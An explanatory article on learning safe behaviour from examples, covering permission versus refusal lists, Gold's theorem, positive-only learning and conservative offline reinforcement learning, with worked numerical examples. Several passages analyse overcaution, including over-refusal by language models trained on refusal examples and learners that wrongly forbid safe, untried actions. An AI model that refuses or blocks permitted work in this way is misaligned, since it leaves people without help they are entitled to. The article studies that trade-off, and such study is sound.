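# Defining safe behaviour by examples: what is wrongly forbidden and what is wrongly permitted

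## How examples draw a line between safe and unsafe

An AI system can learn which behaviour is safe from examples instead of written rules. In robotics, the examples are usually recorded demonstrations of behaviour. For language models, they are often harmful requests paired with refusals. The examples cover only some of the situations the system will meet. In other situations, the outcome depends on how it generalises from the examples, and it may wrongly forbid a safe action or wrongly permit an unsafe one.

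Designers turn to examples because the rules are hard to write. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe a friend who makes toast or washes up in someone else's kitchen. Nobody tells the friend not to break the plates. A household robot has to be given that constraint or learn it, and an engineer who can easily cap the torque of a joint has no obvious formula for "do not break plates". The owner may well forget to mention plates, since a human helper would take the point for granted. Recordings of people clearing tables without breaking anything contain the constraint even though nobody has stated it. They also contain habits that have nothing to do with safety, such as lifting everything with the right hand, and they do not show which regularities matter.

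### Basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to maximize a total numerical score. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions. A situation, or "state", is everything about the world that bears on the next decision, for example that a plate is near the edge of the table and the robot's gripper is empty. An action is one thing the robot can do there, such as closing the gripper on the rim. A policy is a rule, usually learned, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. One policy might grip the plate nine times in ten and wait otherwise.

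Reward is the score for a single step, such as one point whenever a plate reaches the dishwasher. Value is the total reward the robot can expect from some point onwards if it follows a given policy. Gripping the plate earns no reward, but its value is high because a point usually follows a few steps later.

A constrained decision process adds a second score, the cost, and sets a ceiling on it. For example, the robot should clear as many plates as possible while breaking, on average, no more than one a year. The designer seeks the policy π that maximises J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ δ, where J(π, r) is the expected total reward, J(π, c) is the expected total cost and δ is the ceiling. When a designer learns safety from demonstrations, the cost c is typically the unknown part.

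Coverage is the range of situations and actions in the examples, and how densely the examples sample that range. Fifty recordings of dinner plates and one of a wine glass give good coverage of plates but very little of glasses. Support is the set of situation-action pairs that appear in the data with probability above zero. If the recorded person sometimes carries two plates at once but never six, carrying two is in the support and carrying six is outside it, however long the recording runs.

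### Four combinations and two errors

A learner that takes demonstrations as permission permits the actions they cover and forbids all others. It is wrong when it forbids a safe action that the demonstrations don't cover or permits an unsafe one that they do.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | Permitted, correctly | Wrongly permitted if the demonstrator did something dangerous |
| Uncovered | Wrongly forbidden if the learner keeps to the data | Wrongly permitted if the learner extends the data too far |

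The dataset shows whether an action is covered, but the learner has to rely on some assumption to judge whether an uncovered action is safe. A covered action can be unsafe too, as when the person in the recordings stacks wet plates too high and they happen not to fall, but such cases are usually far fewer than the uncovered ones.

Suppose a robot has 1,000 possible actions, 700 safe and 300 unsafe, and its demonstrations contain 200 of the safe ones and none of the unsafe ones. A learner that allows only those 200 never takes an unsafe action, but it forbids 500 safe ones, or 71 per cent of the safe actions. If the learner also allows actions similar to the demonstrated ones, it might permit 560 safe actions, wrongly forbidding only 140, but also permit 40 unsafe ones.

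The extension permits 360 more safe actions and 40 more unsafe ones, a ratio of nine to one. If all actions come up equally often, the strict learner is the better choice if one wrongly permitted action does more harm than nine wrongly forbidden ones. That is probably true when the action involves boiling water near a child, but probably not when the worst result is a chipped saucer. The figure of 40 also depends on what "similar" means. For example, a learner that compares shapes will handle a glass bowl in the same way as a steel one. Each additional safe demonstration takes an action off the list of 500 without permitting anything unsafe, but somebody has to record it.

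### Listing what is allowed and listing what is refused

In the example so far, the demonstrations mark what is allowed, and the learner forbids the rest. Examples can also mark what the system should refuse and leave everything else to its existing behaviour. Refusal training for language models mostly works this way. The model can already answer almost anything, and the examples show it what to refuse.

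Computer security has long had the same choice between a list of permissions and a list of exclusions. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued in 1975 that designers should "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion" (reproduced for a university course in Levchenko, 2017, *CSE 127*). They reasoned that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to deny access to somebody who should have it, and who soon complains, while a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to give access to somebody who shouldn't have it, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

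Whether the examples show permitted or refused actions also determines which error a learned system makes by treating similar actions alike. Suppose that, for the same 1,000 actions, the examples mark 100 of the 300 unsafe ones as refused, and the system would otherwise permit everything. If it refuses only those 100, it forbids nothing safe but permits 200 unsafe actions. If it also refuses similar-looking actions, it might stop 240 of the unsafe actions, along with 70 safe ones.

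| Learner | Safe actions wrongly forbidden | Unsafe actions wrongly permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Allows only the 200 demonstrated actions | 500 | 0 |
| Also allows similar actions | 140 | 40 |
| Refuses only the 100 marked actions | 0 | 200 |
| Also refuses similar actions | 70 | 60 |

An unsafe action that resembles an allowed example gets through, while a safe action that resembles a refused example is blocked, an error called over-refusal in language models. If an action resembles no example, a list of allowed actions blocks it, whether or not it is safe. With a list of refusals, the system falls back on its earlier habits, so an unsafe action may get through.

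Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for permission lists assumes that doing nothing is safe. In *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, Massacci points out that this was reasonable for systems built for using stored information, because a user whose request fails is no worse off than before. Doing nothing can be dangerous when software controls physical objects. Massacci's starkest example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which faulty sensors misled the anti-stall software, and the software overrode the pilots within nine seconds when they tried to take control. Similarly, a robot that forbids itself every movement because none of its demonstrations covers the situation could be left holding a pan of hot oil.

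### Gold's theorem

More data may not close the gap between demonstrated and safe actions. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that, for some collections of possible answers, no amount of data is enough to learn the right one from positive examples alone. Gold wrote about languages, but his argument needs only sets, so it also applies to sets of safe actions.

Suppose a learner must work out from examples how high a robot may safely stack plates. The candidate answers are that only single plates are safe, that stacks of up to two are safe, up to three, and so on, and that stacks of any height are safe. Each answer permits every stack that the previous one does, and "any height" permits them all. The learner sees an endless sequence of safe stacks, in any order and with repeats, in which every safe height appears at least once. After each example, it names one of the candidate answers. It succeeds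 if from some point on it always names the right one. Gold's theorem is that no learner succeeds on every candidate in such a collection.

Johnson (2004) sets out the proof in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*. Suppose a learner succeeds on every finite limit. If it is shown only single plates, it must eventually settle on "one". If stacks of two are then added, it must eventually settle on "two", and so on for ever. The whole sequence contains stacks of every height, so it is a valid presentation of the answer "any height". But the learner changes its mind infinitely often during the sequence, so it fails on that answer.

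The reason is that positive examples can show that a guess is too small but not that it is too large. If the learner has settled on "up to five" and a safe stack of six appears, the example contradicts the guess. If the learner has settled on "any height" and the truth is "up to seven", every later positive example is a stack of seven or fewer, which fits the guess. A single negative example, such as a collapsed stack of eight, would show that the guess is too large. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) recounts from Gold's paper that this difficulty disappears for every countable collection when the learner has both positive and negative examples.

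People have often read too much into the theorem. Johnson collects several misreadings, including the idea that learning fails because the individual sets are complex. Only the relations between the sets matter, so a collection with a single member, however intricate, is trivially learnable. A built-in preference for the smaller set doesn't help either, because the proof covers every possible learner, including those with that preference. Dana Angluin later showed that a countable collection is learnable exactly when each set has a finite group of members, a "tell-tale", that no smaller set in the collection also contains in full. "Any height" has no tell-tale, because any finite group of stacks also fits under some finite limit.

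But the theorem uses a strict standard of success, under which the learner has no deadline but must eventually be exactly right for every possible order of examples. Johnson compares the theorem with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which rules out a machine that computes every arithmetical truth but doesn't prevent people from making calculators. Gold's theorem doesn't apply to the robot with 1,000 actions, because only finitely many sets can be formed from them. If the robot permits exactly the actions it has seen, it will be right once all 700 safe actions have appeared, but so far only 200 have.

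### Learning from a limited sample

In statistical learning theory, the more practical question is how many randomly drawn examples are needed to keep the error below a chosen level with a chosen probability. Gold's asymmetry also holds in this setting, since a rule that permits everything fits every possible sample of safe examples. The cautious alternative is to permit an action only if every candidate rule that fits the examples permits it. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, call the set of actions permitted this way the closure. If the true rule is among the candidates, the closure contains nothing unsafe.

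How much the learner wrongly forbids depends on the shape of the candidates. Suppose that safety depends on grip force and lifting speed, and that the safe combinations fill a rectangle whose sides the learner does not know. The closure is then the smallest rectangle around the demonstrated points. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) includes such boxes among the families that always contain the closure. The learner wrongly forbids only a rim along the four sides of the true rectangle. Consider a strip just inside each side that holds 1.25 per cent of safe behaviour. If every strip contains a demonstration, the rim holds at most 5 per cent. The chance that n independent demonstrations all miss a given strip is 0.9875 to the power n, so the chance that they miss at least one of the four is at most four times that, which is below 5 per cent once n reaches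 350. So 350 demonstrations give at least a 95 per cent chance of wrongly forbidding no more than 5 per cent of safe behaviour, with nothing wrongly permitted.

Other shapes are much harder to learn. If the boundary is a straight line at an unknown angle, with everything on one side safe, no fixed number of positive examples is enough for every distribution. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) mentions this old result as typical of the field. Suppose many possible actions lie on a circle. A straight line can cut off any one of them and leave the others on the safe side, so demonstrations of some never show whether the rest are safe. A learner that keeps to the closure therefore forbids every action on the circle that it has not seen, while a learner that extends further may permit the one unsafe action, which may come up half the time.

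A designer might also require the learned rule to have the same form as the true one, here a straight line, which makes the choice between the errors explicit. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) explain in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* that whenever the closure does not have the required form, the learner must either permit something that the sample does not show to be safe or forbid something that it has seen.

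Extra information can make up for the lack of labelled negative examples. Lee and colleagues add a set of unlabelled reference cases, roughly a record of actions that might come up. Under a mild condition on how well that record represents real use, positive examples are then enough to learn every family of rules that can be learned in the ordinary way, from both positive and negative examples. Kalavasis and colleagues note that nearly all such results use the unlabelled cases to produce negative ones, by treating an action as probably unsafe if it is common in the record but absent from the demonstrations.

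That last inference is shaky when the demonstrators are human. The theorems assume that positive examples are drawn at random from all safe behaviour, so that each safe action appears about as often as it would in use. But people clear a table the way they always do, so the data leave out safe actions that aren't among their habits, and another thousand recordings of the same people would not add them.

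## An action missing from the data, valued at its worst

In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise reward from a fixed dataset, with no new trials. These algorithms usually give a low value to actions missing from the dataset, so that the learned policy avoids them. Researchers introduced this approach, called conservatism or pessimism, to correct an error in the learned values. It does correct the error, but it also makes the system forbid safe actions only because they are missing from the dataset.

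### Guesses that are too high

Learning from recorded data is attractive where trials are dangerous. Levine and colleagues give the example of medicine, where records of past treatments exist but nobody could let a half-trained policy experiment on patients. To improve on the physicians, the policy must at some point choose a treatment they did not, and the learner has to estimate what the result would have been.

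It makes the estimate with a value function, Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on. Each record in the dataset consists of a situation s, an action a, the reward r that followed and the next situation s′. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward r comes from the record. The rest of the target is the learner's own estimate, and it includes actions that nobody tried in s′.

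Suppose there are ten untried actions in s′, each truly worth 5, and the learner's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average out to zero, but training values s′ by the highest of the ten estimates, which is typically about 8. This overestimate passes to the action that led to s′, and from there to the action before that. The learned policy chooses the action with the highest estimate, which here is the one with the largest overestimate.

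In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would try that action, receive 5 and lower its estimate. Offline, it cannot try the action to correct the estimate, and the errors build up with each round of training. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a standard algorithm learned from fixed recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The algorithm's performance first improved, then fell sharply as training continued. Larger datasets did not generally prevent this collapse, whereas ordinary overfitting would shrink with more data.

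### Conservative Q-Learning

A standard remedy is to push down the values that are likely to be too high. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do this by adding two terms to the training objective. Write π for the policy that the system is learning and β for the recorded behaviour. In each round, the new value function is the one that minimises

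α · (E_π[Q(s, a)] − E_β[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

where E stands for an average over the situations in the dataset. The first average takes the actions that π would choose, and the other two take the recorded actions.

The squared term is the ordinary training loss. It fits the values of recorded actions to the rewards that followed them, but it supplies no target for an untried action. The first term lowers the values of the actions that π favours, and since π favours actions with high values, it mainly lowers overestimates. The second term raises the values of recorded actions. If an action is as common in π as in the recordings, the two terms cancel. The number α scales both terms. In one version, Kumar and colleagues replace the first average with log Σ exp Q(s, a), a smooth form of the maximum, which always lowers the highest values in each situation the most.

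The size of the correction is easy to work out if the learner stores a separate value for every situation and action. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α · (π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1)

Suppose people in the recordings grip a plate by the rim 90 per cent of the time and by the base 10 per cent, while the learned policy would use each grip half the time. With α = 1, gripping the base loses 0.5/0.1 − 1 = 4 points of value, and gripping the rim gains 0.44. The policy's average value falls by 1.78. If people had gripped the base only once in a thousand times, that grip would lose 499 points. The formula sets no limit on the loss for an action that never appears in the recordings. In practice, only a neural network's tendency to give similar actions similar values keeps that action's value from falling without limit.

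Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, the estimated value of the policy is very probably no higher than its true value. The guarantee applies to the average over the policy's actions and not to each action, as the gain for the rim shows. Without the term that raises the values of recorded actions, the estimate would be a lower bound for every action, but further below the true value. The α that the proof requires only has to outweigh the sampling error, so it shrinks as the data grow, halving when there are four times as many records of each situation.

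In tests, the method often earned two to five times the reward of earlier offline methods, and it took fewer than 20 lines of extra code. According to the project page, *Conservative Q-Learning*, the method's value estimates stayed below the rewards the policies actually earned, whereas two earlier approaches tended to overestimate them.

But the underestimate can be large for good actions. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed recordings of expert and random behaviour for two simulated robots and found that Conservative Q-Learning did worse as the random share grew. The formula suggests why. Suppose the learned policy always takes the expert's action, and random behaviour almost never includes it. If half of the recordings come from experts, the penalty is (1/0.5 − 1)α, or α. If random recordings are then added until the experts' share falls to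 a tenth, the penalty is 9α. The expert's action is as good as before and appears in the dataset the same number of times, but its penalty is nine times as large because the dataset now contains more bad behaviour.

### The lowest possible reward

Other, stricter conservative methods compute the target by taking the maximum only over actions that the dataset contains for s′. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that this update is equivalent to giving every situation-action pair outside the dataset the lowest possible reward.

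The proof starts from a set of possible worlds that all match the dataset wherever it has records. For an unrecorded state-action pair, the reward may be anything between −R and R, and the agent then falls into a dead end that it can never leave. The learner plans for the worst world in the set, where an unrecorded pair brings a reward of −R now and at every later step. This adds up to −R − γR − γ²R − …, or −R/(1 − γ), which is the lowest possible total (−100 when R = 1 and γ = 0.99). Since no recorded action can be worth less, leaving out the unrecorded ones does not change the maximum.

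The result covers several well-known algorithms, including BCQ, BEAR and Implicit Q-Learning. Ni and colleagues do not list Conservative Q-Learning, whose penalty grows as an action becomes rarer in the data relative to how often the policy would take it.

If the people in the kitchen recordings always carried plates in the right hand, such an algorithm values carrying one in the left hand at −100, the same as throwing it at the wall, although the dataset contains no evidence against using the left hand. The algorithm behaves like the strict learner that allowed only the 200 demonstrated actions. Worse, in a situation missing from the dataset, every action is valued at −100, so the agent cannot use these values to choose between them.

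### Two arms, one of them untried

Ni and colleagues show the downside of this caution in a very small problem, a bandit with two arms. Each pull of an arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, with a fixed probability for each arm, and the agent has 100 pulls. The first arm gives a reward of 1 half the time. The dataset records only pulls of the first arm, so it contains no information about the second.

They trained an ensemble, a group of models that each predict the payoffs from the same data. The models' predictions were close together for the first arm and about ten times as spread out for the second. A conservative agent can use this spread, U, as a measure of uncertainty and subtract a penalty λU from each arm's predicted reward.

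Suppose the spread is 0.03 for the first arm and 0.3 for the second, and the second arm really pays 0.8, exactly as the models predict on average. With λ = 2, the first arm scores 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44 and the second 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The agent pulls the first arm and learns nothing about the second, so the scores stay the same and it pulls the first arm again. After 100 pulls it has about 50 points. With these numbers, any λ above about 1.1 has the same effect, and the agent would keep pulling the first arm even if the second paid out every time.

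The alternative is to drop the penalty and train the agent on all the models at once. A conservative agent in the strict sense maximises its reward in the worst world that fits the data:

max over π of min over m of J(π, m)

where J(π, m) is the total reward of policy π in world m. A Bayesian agent maximises its average reward over those worlds, each weighted by how probable it is given the data:

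max over π of E_m[J(π, m)]

The second arm is better than the first in some of the models and worse in others. The agent does not know which model it faces, but its policy can depend on the rewards it has received so far. It does well across this mixture if it tries the second arm for a while to learn how good it is, then keeps it only if it seems better than the first.

Suppose the trial takes ten pulls and the agent then picks the better arm for the remaining 90.

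| The second arm pays | Conservative agent | Agent that tests for ten pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 50 | 10 × 0.8 + 90 × 0.8 = about 80 |
| 0.2 | about 50 | 10 × 0.2 + 90 × 0.5 = about 47 |

Those sums hold only if ten pulls show which arm is better, which they nearly always do here. If the agent keeps the second arm only after six or more successes, it wrongly gives up the 0.8 arm about 3 per cent of the time and wrongly keeps the 0.2 arm less than 1 per cent of the time. Either mistake loses 27 points, so the averages drop only to about 79 and just under 47. If the second arm paid 0.55, the agent would often choose wrongly after ten pulls, but it would lose few points by doing so.

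The test gains 30 points in the good case and loses 3 in the bad one, so it is worth making if the chance of the good case is above one in eleven. Similarly, in Ni and colleagues' experiment, the trained Bayesian agent did much better than the conservative one when the second arm was better, and slightly worse when that arm was worse.

Ni and colleagues also prove that datasets exist on which the Bayesian policy beats the worst-case policy by a definite margin. This advantage is more likely when the dataset is small or the recorded behaviour is far from the best. It requires the data to reasonably cover both what the Bayesian policy itself will do and what the best policy would do, a condition they call the "price of Bayesianism".

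### Training without the penalty

One pull of a bandit has no effect on the next, but in most tasks actions have consequences many steps later, and the overestimates return once the penalty is removed. NEUBAY, the algorithm that Ni and colleagues built on the "neutral Bayesian" principle, controls these overestimates without the penalty.

It learns 100 world models, each of which predicts the next situation and the reward, and then trains the policy on a mixture of recorded data and imagined runs. Each imagined run uses one randomly chosen model throughout. The policy has a memory, so it can infer during a run which kind of world it is in. After H imagined steps, the target for the first action is the sum of the H predicted rewards plus γ^H times a value estimate for everything that follows. The overestimates come mainly from this value estimate. With γ = 0.99, its weight is 0.95 after five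 steps but less than 0.01 after 500.

NEUBAY routinely simulates 64 to 512 steps ahead, whereas earlier methods usually stopped within 20. When Ni and colleagues cut the runs shorter, the estimated values rose sharply, and with the strictest cut-off the scores fell almost to zero on 16 datasets. Small prediction errors compound over long runs, so NEUBAY ends a run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. The dataset still limits how far the algorithm relies on its predictions, but the algorithm does not penalise an action beyond that limit.

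Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with leading conservative methods on 33 datasets from simulated robotics. Twenty-one involve robots that run or hop, six involve a robotic arm that handles a pen, a door or a hammer, and six involve a four-legged robot in a maze. The recordings include random movement, human demonstrations and the behaviour of well-trained policies.

| Recordings | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
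|---|---|---|
| Low quality, such as random movement | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

NEUBAY set a new record on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. But its average scores were lower than those of the best conservative methods. On the two sets of running and hopping tasks, it averaged 80.1 and 64.7, compared with 83.6 and 73.3 for the best conservative methods. It averaged 21.1 on the robotic arm tasks and 28.8 in the mazes, compared with 28.1 and 64.9 for the best rival methods that also learn a world model.

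NEUBAY differs from the other algorithms in many ways besides conservatism, so Ni and colleagues also tested it with a penalty put back in and nothing else changed. On the first set of running and hopping tasks, small penalties made almost no difference to the average score, while the largest lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. Heavy penalties significantly lowered scores on six of eight low-quality datasets. But a penalty raised the score on one hopping task from 54.2 to 105.8, and on a pen-handling task with human demonstrations from 20.8 to 35.9. A penalty did not always help with narrow data, however. In the mazes, even the smallest one cut the average on the four tasks where NEUBAY scored at all from 43.2 to 5.0.

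Each task that gained from a penalty needed a different one. Ni and colleagues chose two other settings for each dataset by running the finished policies in the true environment, and settings for the methods they compare with were chosen the same way. A hospital that uses offline learning because it cannot experiment on patients could not do this. The scores measure only reward, so they do not show how many of the newly permitted actions would be unsafe outside a simulation.

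The 15 narrow datasets are probably the most relevant to teaching safe behaviour by demonstration, because recordings of competent people with settled habits tend to be good but narrow. A conservative learner trained on such data will wrongly forbid a great deal. But the models have little information about what lies outside the recordings, and Ni and colleagues suggest that their current method of representing uncertainty may be inadequate there.

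### Penalising only distant actions

A designer can also keep the penalty and apply it to fewer actions. *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (Shimizu, Levine and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that neural networks are fairly good at estimating between known points (interpolation) and poor at estimating beyond them (extrapolation). If the recordings show a robot gripping plates with forces of 4 and 6 newtons, a network can probably estimate the value of 5 newtons, but its estimate for 40 newtons is little better than a guess. Conservative Q-Learning may penalise both forces.

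Shimizu and colleagues measure the distance from an action to the nearest action that the dataset contains for the same situation. If the distance is at least a threshold δ, the action counts as out of distribution. The training objective is then

α · E_far[Q(s, a)] + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

where the first average covers only those actions of the learned policy that lie beyond the threshold. Nearer actions keep whatever value the network gives them. The term that raised the recorded actions is gone, since the method no longer pushes them down.

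The weaker penalty still provably limits overestimation, at least in a simplified setting where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. If the network's error is at most ε for every action within the threshold, then for a suitable α, no action's estimated value exceeds its true value by more than ε. Shimizu and colleagues also prove that the policy's estimated value can lie between the Conservative Q-Learning estimate and the true value. The method outperformed the leading offline methods of the time on standard benchmark tasks.

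Searching the whole dataset for the nearest action would take too long, so the working version trains a second network to reproduce recorded actions. If that network reproduces an action badly, the action is probably unlike the recorded ones. The test counts an action as distant if its reproduction error is above the average for the dataset, so it will count a few actions as distant even though people took them.

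The guarantee depends on the assumption about ε, which is its weak point for safety. Suppose a car's recordings show it passing an obstacle by steering ten degrees to the left or ten degrees to the right. Steering straight ahead is ten degrees from either. If δ is fifteen degrees, the method leaves straight ahead unpenalised, and a network that interpolates between the two good actions will give it a good value, so the car hits the obstacle. A smaller threshold would penalise steering straight ahead, but it would also penalise more of the harmless actions that the method is meant to leave unpenalised. Shimizu and colleagues' threshold measures how much two actions differ as movements, which may be very different from how much their consequences differ.

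### When there is no second chance

Exploration looks low-risk in the bandit example because a bad pull loses few points and the agent can stop. There, a one-in-eleven chance that the second arm is good is enough to justify testing it. If testing a bad arm instead broke the machine and lost 1,000 points, while testing a good one still gained 30, the agent would have to be at least 97 per cent sure that the arm was good, and nobody could be that sure about an arm that is missing from the data.

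A Bayesian agent would reach the same conclusion if its models included the broken machine, but they may not. A dataset of careful driving, for example, contains no crashes, so models trained on it may have no basis for predicting when a crash would happen or how bad it would be. The agent then averages over a hundred possible worlds, none of which includes a crash. A worst-case rule does not need to predict the crash, because it treats every unrecorded action as if it led to disaster.

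Unlike an average, the worst-case calculation also gives the designer a minimum to rely on. If the true world is among those that fit the data, a policy does at least as well there as in the worst of them. Suppose one treatment policy has a value of 10 in 95 out of 100 equally likely worlds and −100 in the other five, while a second policy has a value of 3 in all of them. The first averages 4.5, so a Bayesian agent prefers it, while a worst-case agent chooses the second. Choosing by the average is sensible for a system that sorts parcels, since the losses average out and somebody can correct the system. But for a patient in one of the five bad worlds, no later gain makes up for the loss.

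Mistakes also lead to new situations, where the recordings don't help. Levine and colleagues describe a policy trained to copy correct actions. If it errs in 1 per cent of familiar situations, it would make about one mistake in 100 steps, provided every situation was familiar. But one mistake can lead to an unfamiliar situation, and the policy may then keep making mistakes until the end. The best general bound on the number of mistakes therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. For 100 steps at this error rate, the bound allows a mistake at every step.

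A penalty on untried actions deals with this only indirectly. *Dealing with the Unknown* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) extends the penalty to unfamiliar situations, and cites autonomous driving as a field where overconfident extrapolation can be catastrophic. The algorithm trains several models of how situations change and treats a situation as unfamiliar if the models' predictions of what comes next differ. It lowers the values of unfamiliar situations and raises those of recorded ones, which encourages the agent to stay in familiar situations and return to them if it leaves them. The method matched the best offline methods of its time. But Li and colleagues note that nobody can bound the error of estimates from a limited sample outside the dataset, because the dataset has no rewards or transitions from there.

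The critics of conservatism accept much of this. NEUBAY's designers say the uncertainty penalty can be put back for safety-critical uses. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) focus on systems that keep learning after deployment. They argue that an untried action is uncertain, not inherently undesirable, and that a policy that gives it almost no probability may never take it often enough to show that it is good. They accept that some conservatism may still be necessary, and that a policy can remain averse to risk while it learns from new evidence. The remaining dispute is over how much caution should be the default, which depends on whether the system will get more evidence and whether its users can survive the mistakes that produce it.

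Conservatism does not protect against unsafe actions that are in the data. When somebody stacked wet plates too high without an accident, the stacking earned a good reward, and the second term of Conservative Q-Learning raises the value of stacking them that way again. The method can act as an unstated safety constraint only to the extent that the recorded behaviour was safe.

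## Agents that stay within the data even when given the wrong goal

Offline learning can be so conservative that the dataset matters more than the goal. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on rewards that were useless or the reverse of the true ones, and many still performed well and safely. One task uses the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. In recordings of a mediocre hopper, they replaced every reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the original reward, which made the robot lose points by staying upright.

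The recorded behaviour scored 44 on a scale where random movement scores about 0 and an expert about 100. ATAC, a conservative algorithm, scored 85 with the true reward and 91 to 94 with the wrong ones. The agents with wrong rewards also stayed upright for nearly all of the 1,000 steps, compared with 808 steps for the true reward and 457 in the recordings.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that a conservative algorithm avoids situations the data does not cover, and that in these recordings most ways of staying within the data for long involve hopping competently.

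### Leaving the data as a cost

They call the first part a "survival instinct" and prove that a sufficiently conservative learner behaves as if it were solving a constrained decision process:

maximise J(π, r̃) subject to J(π, c) ≤ 0

Here r̃ is the reward in the dataset, whether right or wrong. The cost c(s, a) is 1 if (s, a) is outside the support of the data and 0 otherwise, so J(π, c) is the expected number of steps outside the data, with later steps discounted. This constraint is not programmed into the algorithm.

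The proof, in simplified form, starts from the fact that the dataset contains no rewards for pairs outside its support. A conservative algorithm therefore has to allow for very low rewards there. Li and colleagues require the algorithm's policy to do nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well, under every reward function that matches the data and goes no lower than some limit elsewhere. If the limit is low enough, one of those functions is r̃ − λc, which subtracts a large penalty λ for each step outside the data.

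Now compare the learned policy with the best policy that never leaves the data and so never pays the penalty. If the learned policy is at most ε worse under this reward function, then

λ · J(π, c) ≤ ε + G

where G is the most that the learned policy could gain in r̃ by leaving the data. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, G is at most 200. If λ is 20,000 and ε is negligible, J(π, c) is at most 0.01, or roughly one step outside the data in every hundred runs. The bound is the same for a right or a wrong r̃, so a wrong reward cannot draw the agent out of the data.

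Li and colleagues show that ATAC, a similar algorithm called PSPI and several others meet the requirement. Conservative Q-Learning is not on their list. The theorem also assumes that the data covers a policy that never leaves the data, and does not account for how hard it may be to find such a policy.

### The key and the lava

A small grid world shows the mechanism. The agent starts in the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and has 20 steps. At each step it moves forward, turns left or turns right. Its reward is 1 for reaching a key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other action. Once it reaches the key, it stays there without penalty.

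The dataset contains 500 episodes. In 100 of them, the agent takes the shortest safe path to the key. In the other 400, it enters the same patch of lava, and the recording stops there. A policy that copies the most common action enters the lava and scores −1.19. PEVI, a conservative algorithm, reaches the key and scores 0.92, the best possible result, whether it is given the true reward or any of the three wrong ones.

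PEVI works backwards from the last step and gives the lowest possible value to anything the data does not contain. Since no recording continues after the lava, the agent's position there gets that value. Suppose the lowest value is −20 and the rewards have their signs reversed. Entering the lava then earns 1, but the −20 that follows makes the whole route worth about −19. The route to the key is worth −0.92, because the recordings continue at the key until the twentieth step. PEVI therefore chooses the key, even though the data now penalises reaching it.

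Entering the lava is a recorded action, so its cost c is 0. The agent avoids it only because the next step would be outside the data. If the 400 episodes had continued to the twentieth step, the lava route would have had as much support as the key route, and an agent with reversed rewards would have taken it. The experimenters had therefore already marked the lava as something to avoid when they stopped the recordings there.

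### Results by dataset

The main experiments compared five algorithms: ATAC, PSPI, Conservative Q-Learning, Implicit Q-Learning and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a desired total reward. Each learned from the true reward and the three wrong ones, on 15 datasets from simulated walking and running robots and 15 from a robotic arm. Including tuning runs and a separate safety test, Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents.

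The table gives ATAC's scores on some of the datasets.

| Robot and source of recordings | Recorded behaviour | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, mediocre policy | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, many policies | 14.8 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
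| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

Hopper and walker2d recordings end when the robot falls, so the longer ones usually show better behaviour, which Li and colleagues call a length bias. This bias is weaker in the datasets from many policies, which contain more ways of staying upright. On those datasets, the wrong rewards lowered ATAC's score by 18 to 53 points.

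HalfCheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, however well the robot runs, so staying within the data does not favour fast running over slow. On the mixture of mediocre and expert recordings, ATAC performed worse than the average recorded behaviour with every wrong reward. With expert recordings alone, the reward hardly mattered, because the only way to stay within the data was to run like an expert.

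An agent can also stay upright without doing the task. The hopper recordings of random movement lasted 22 steps on average. ATAC trained on them with negated rewards kept the hopper upright for 959 steps but scored only 30.5, probably mostly from the bonus for not falling.

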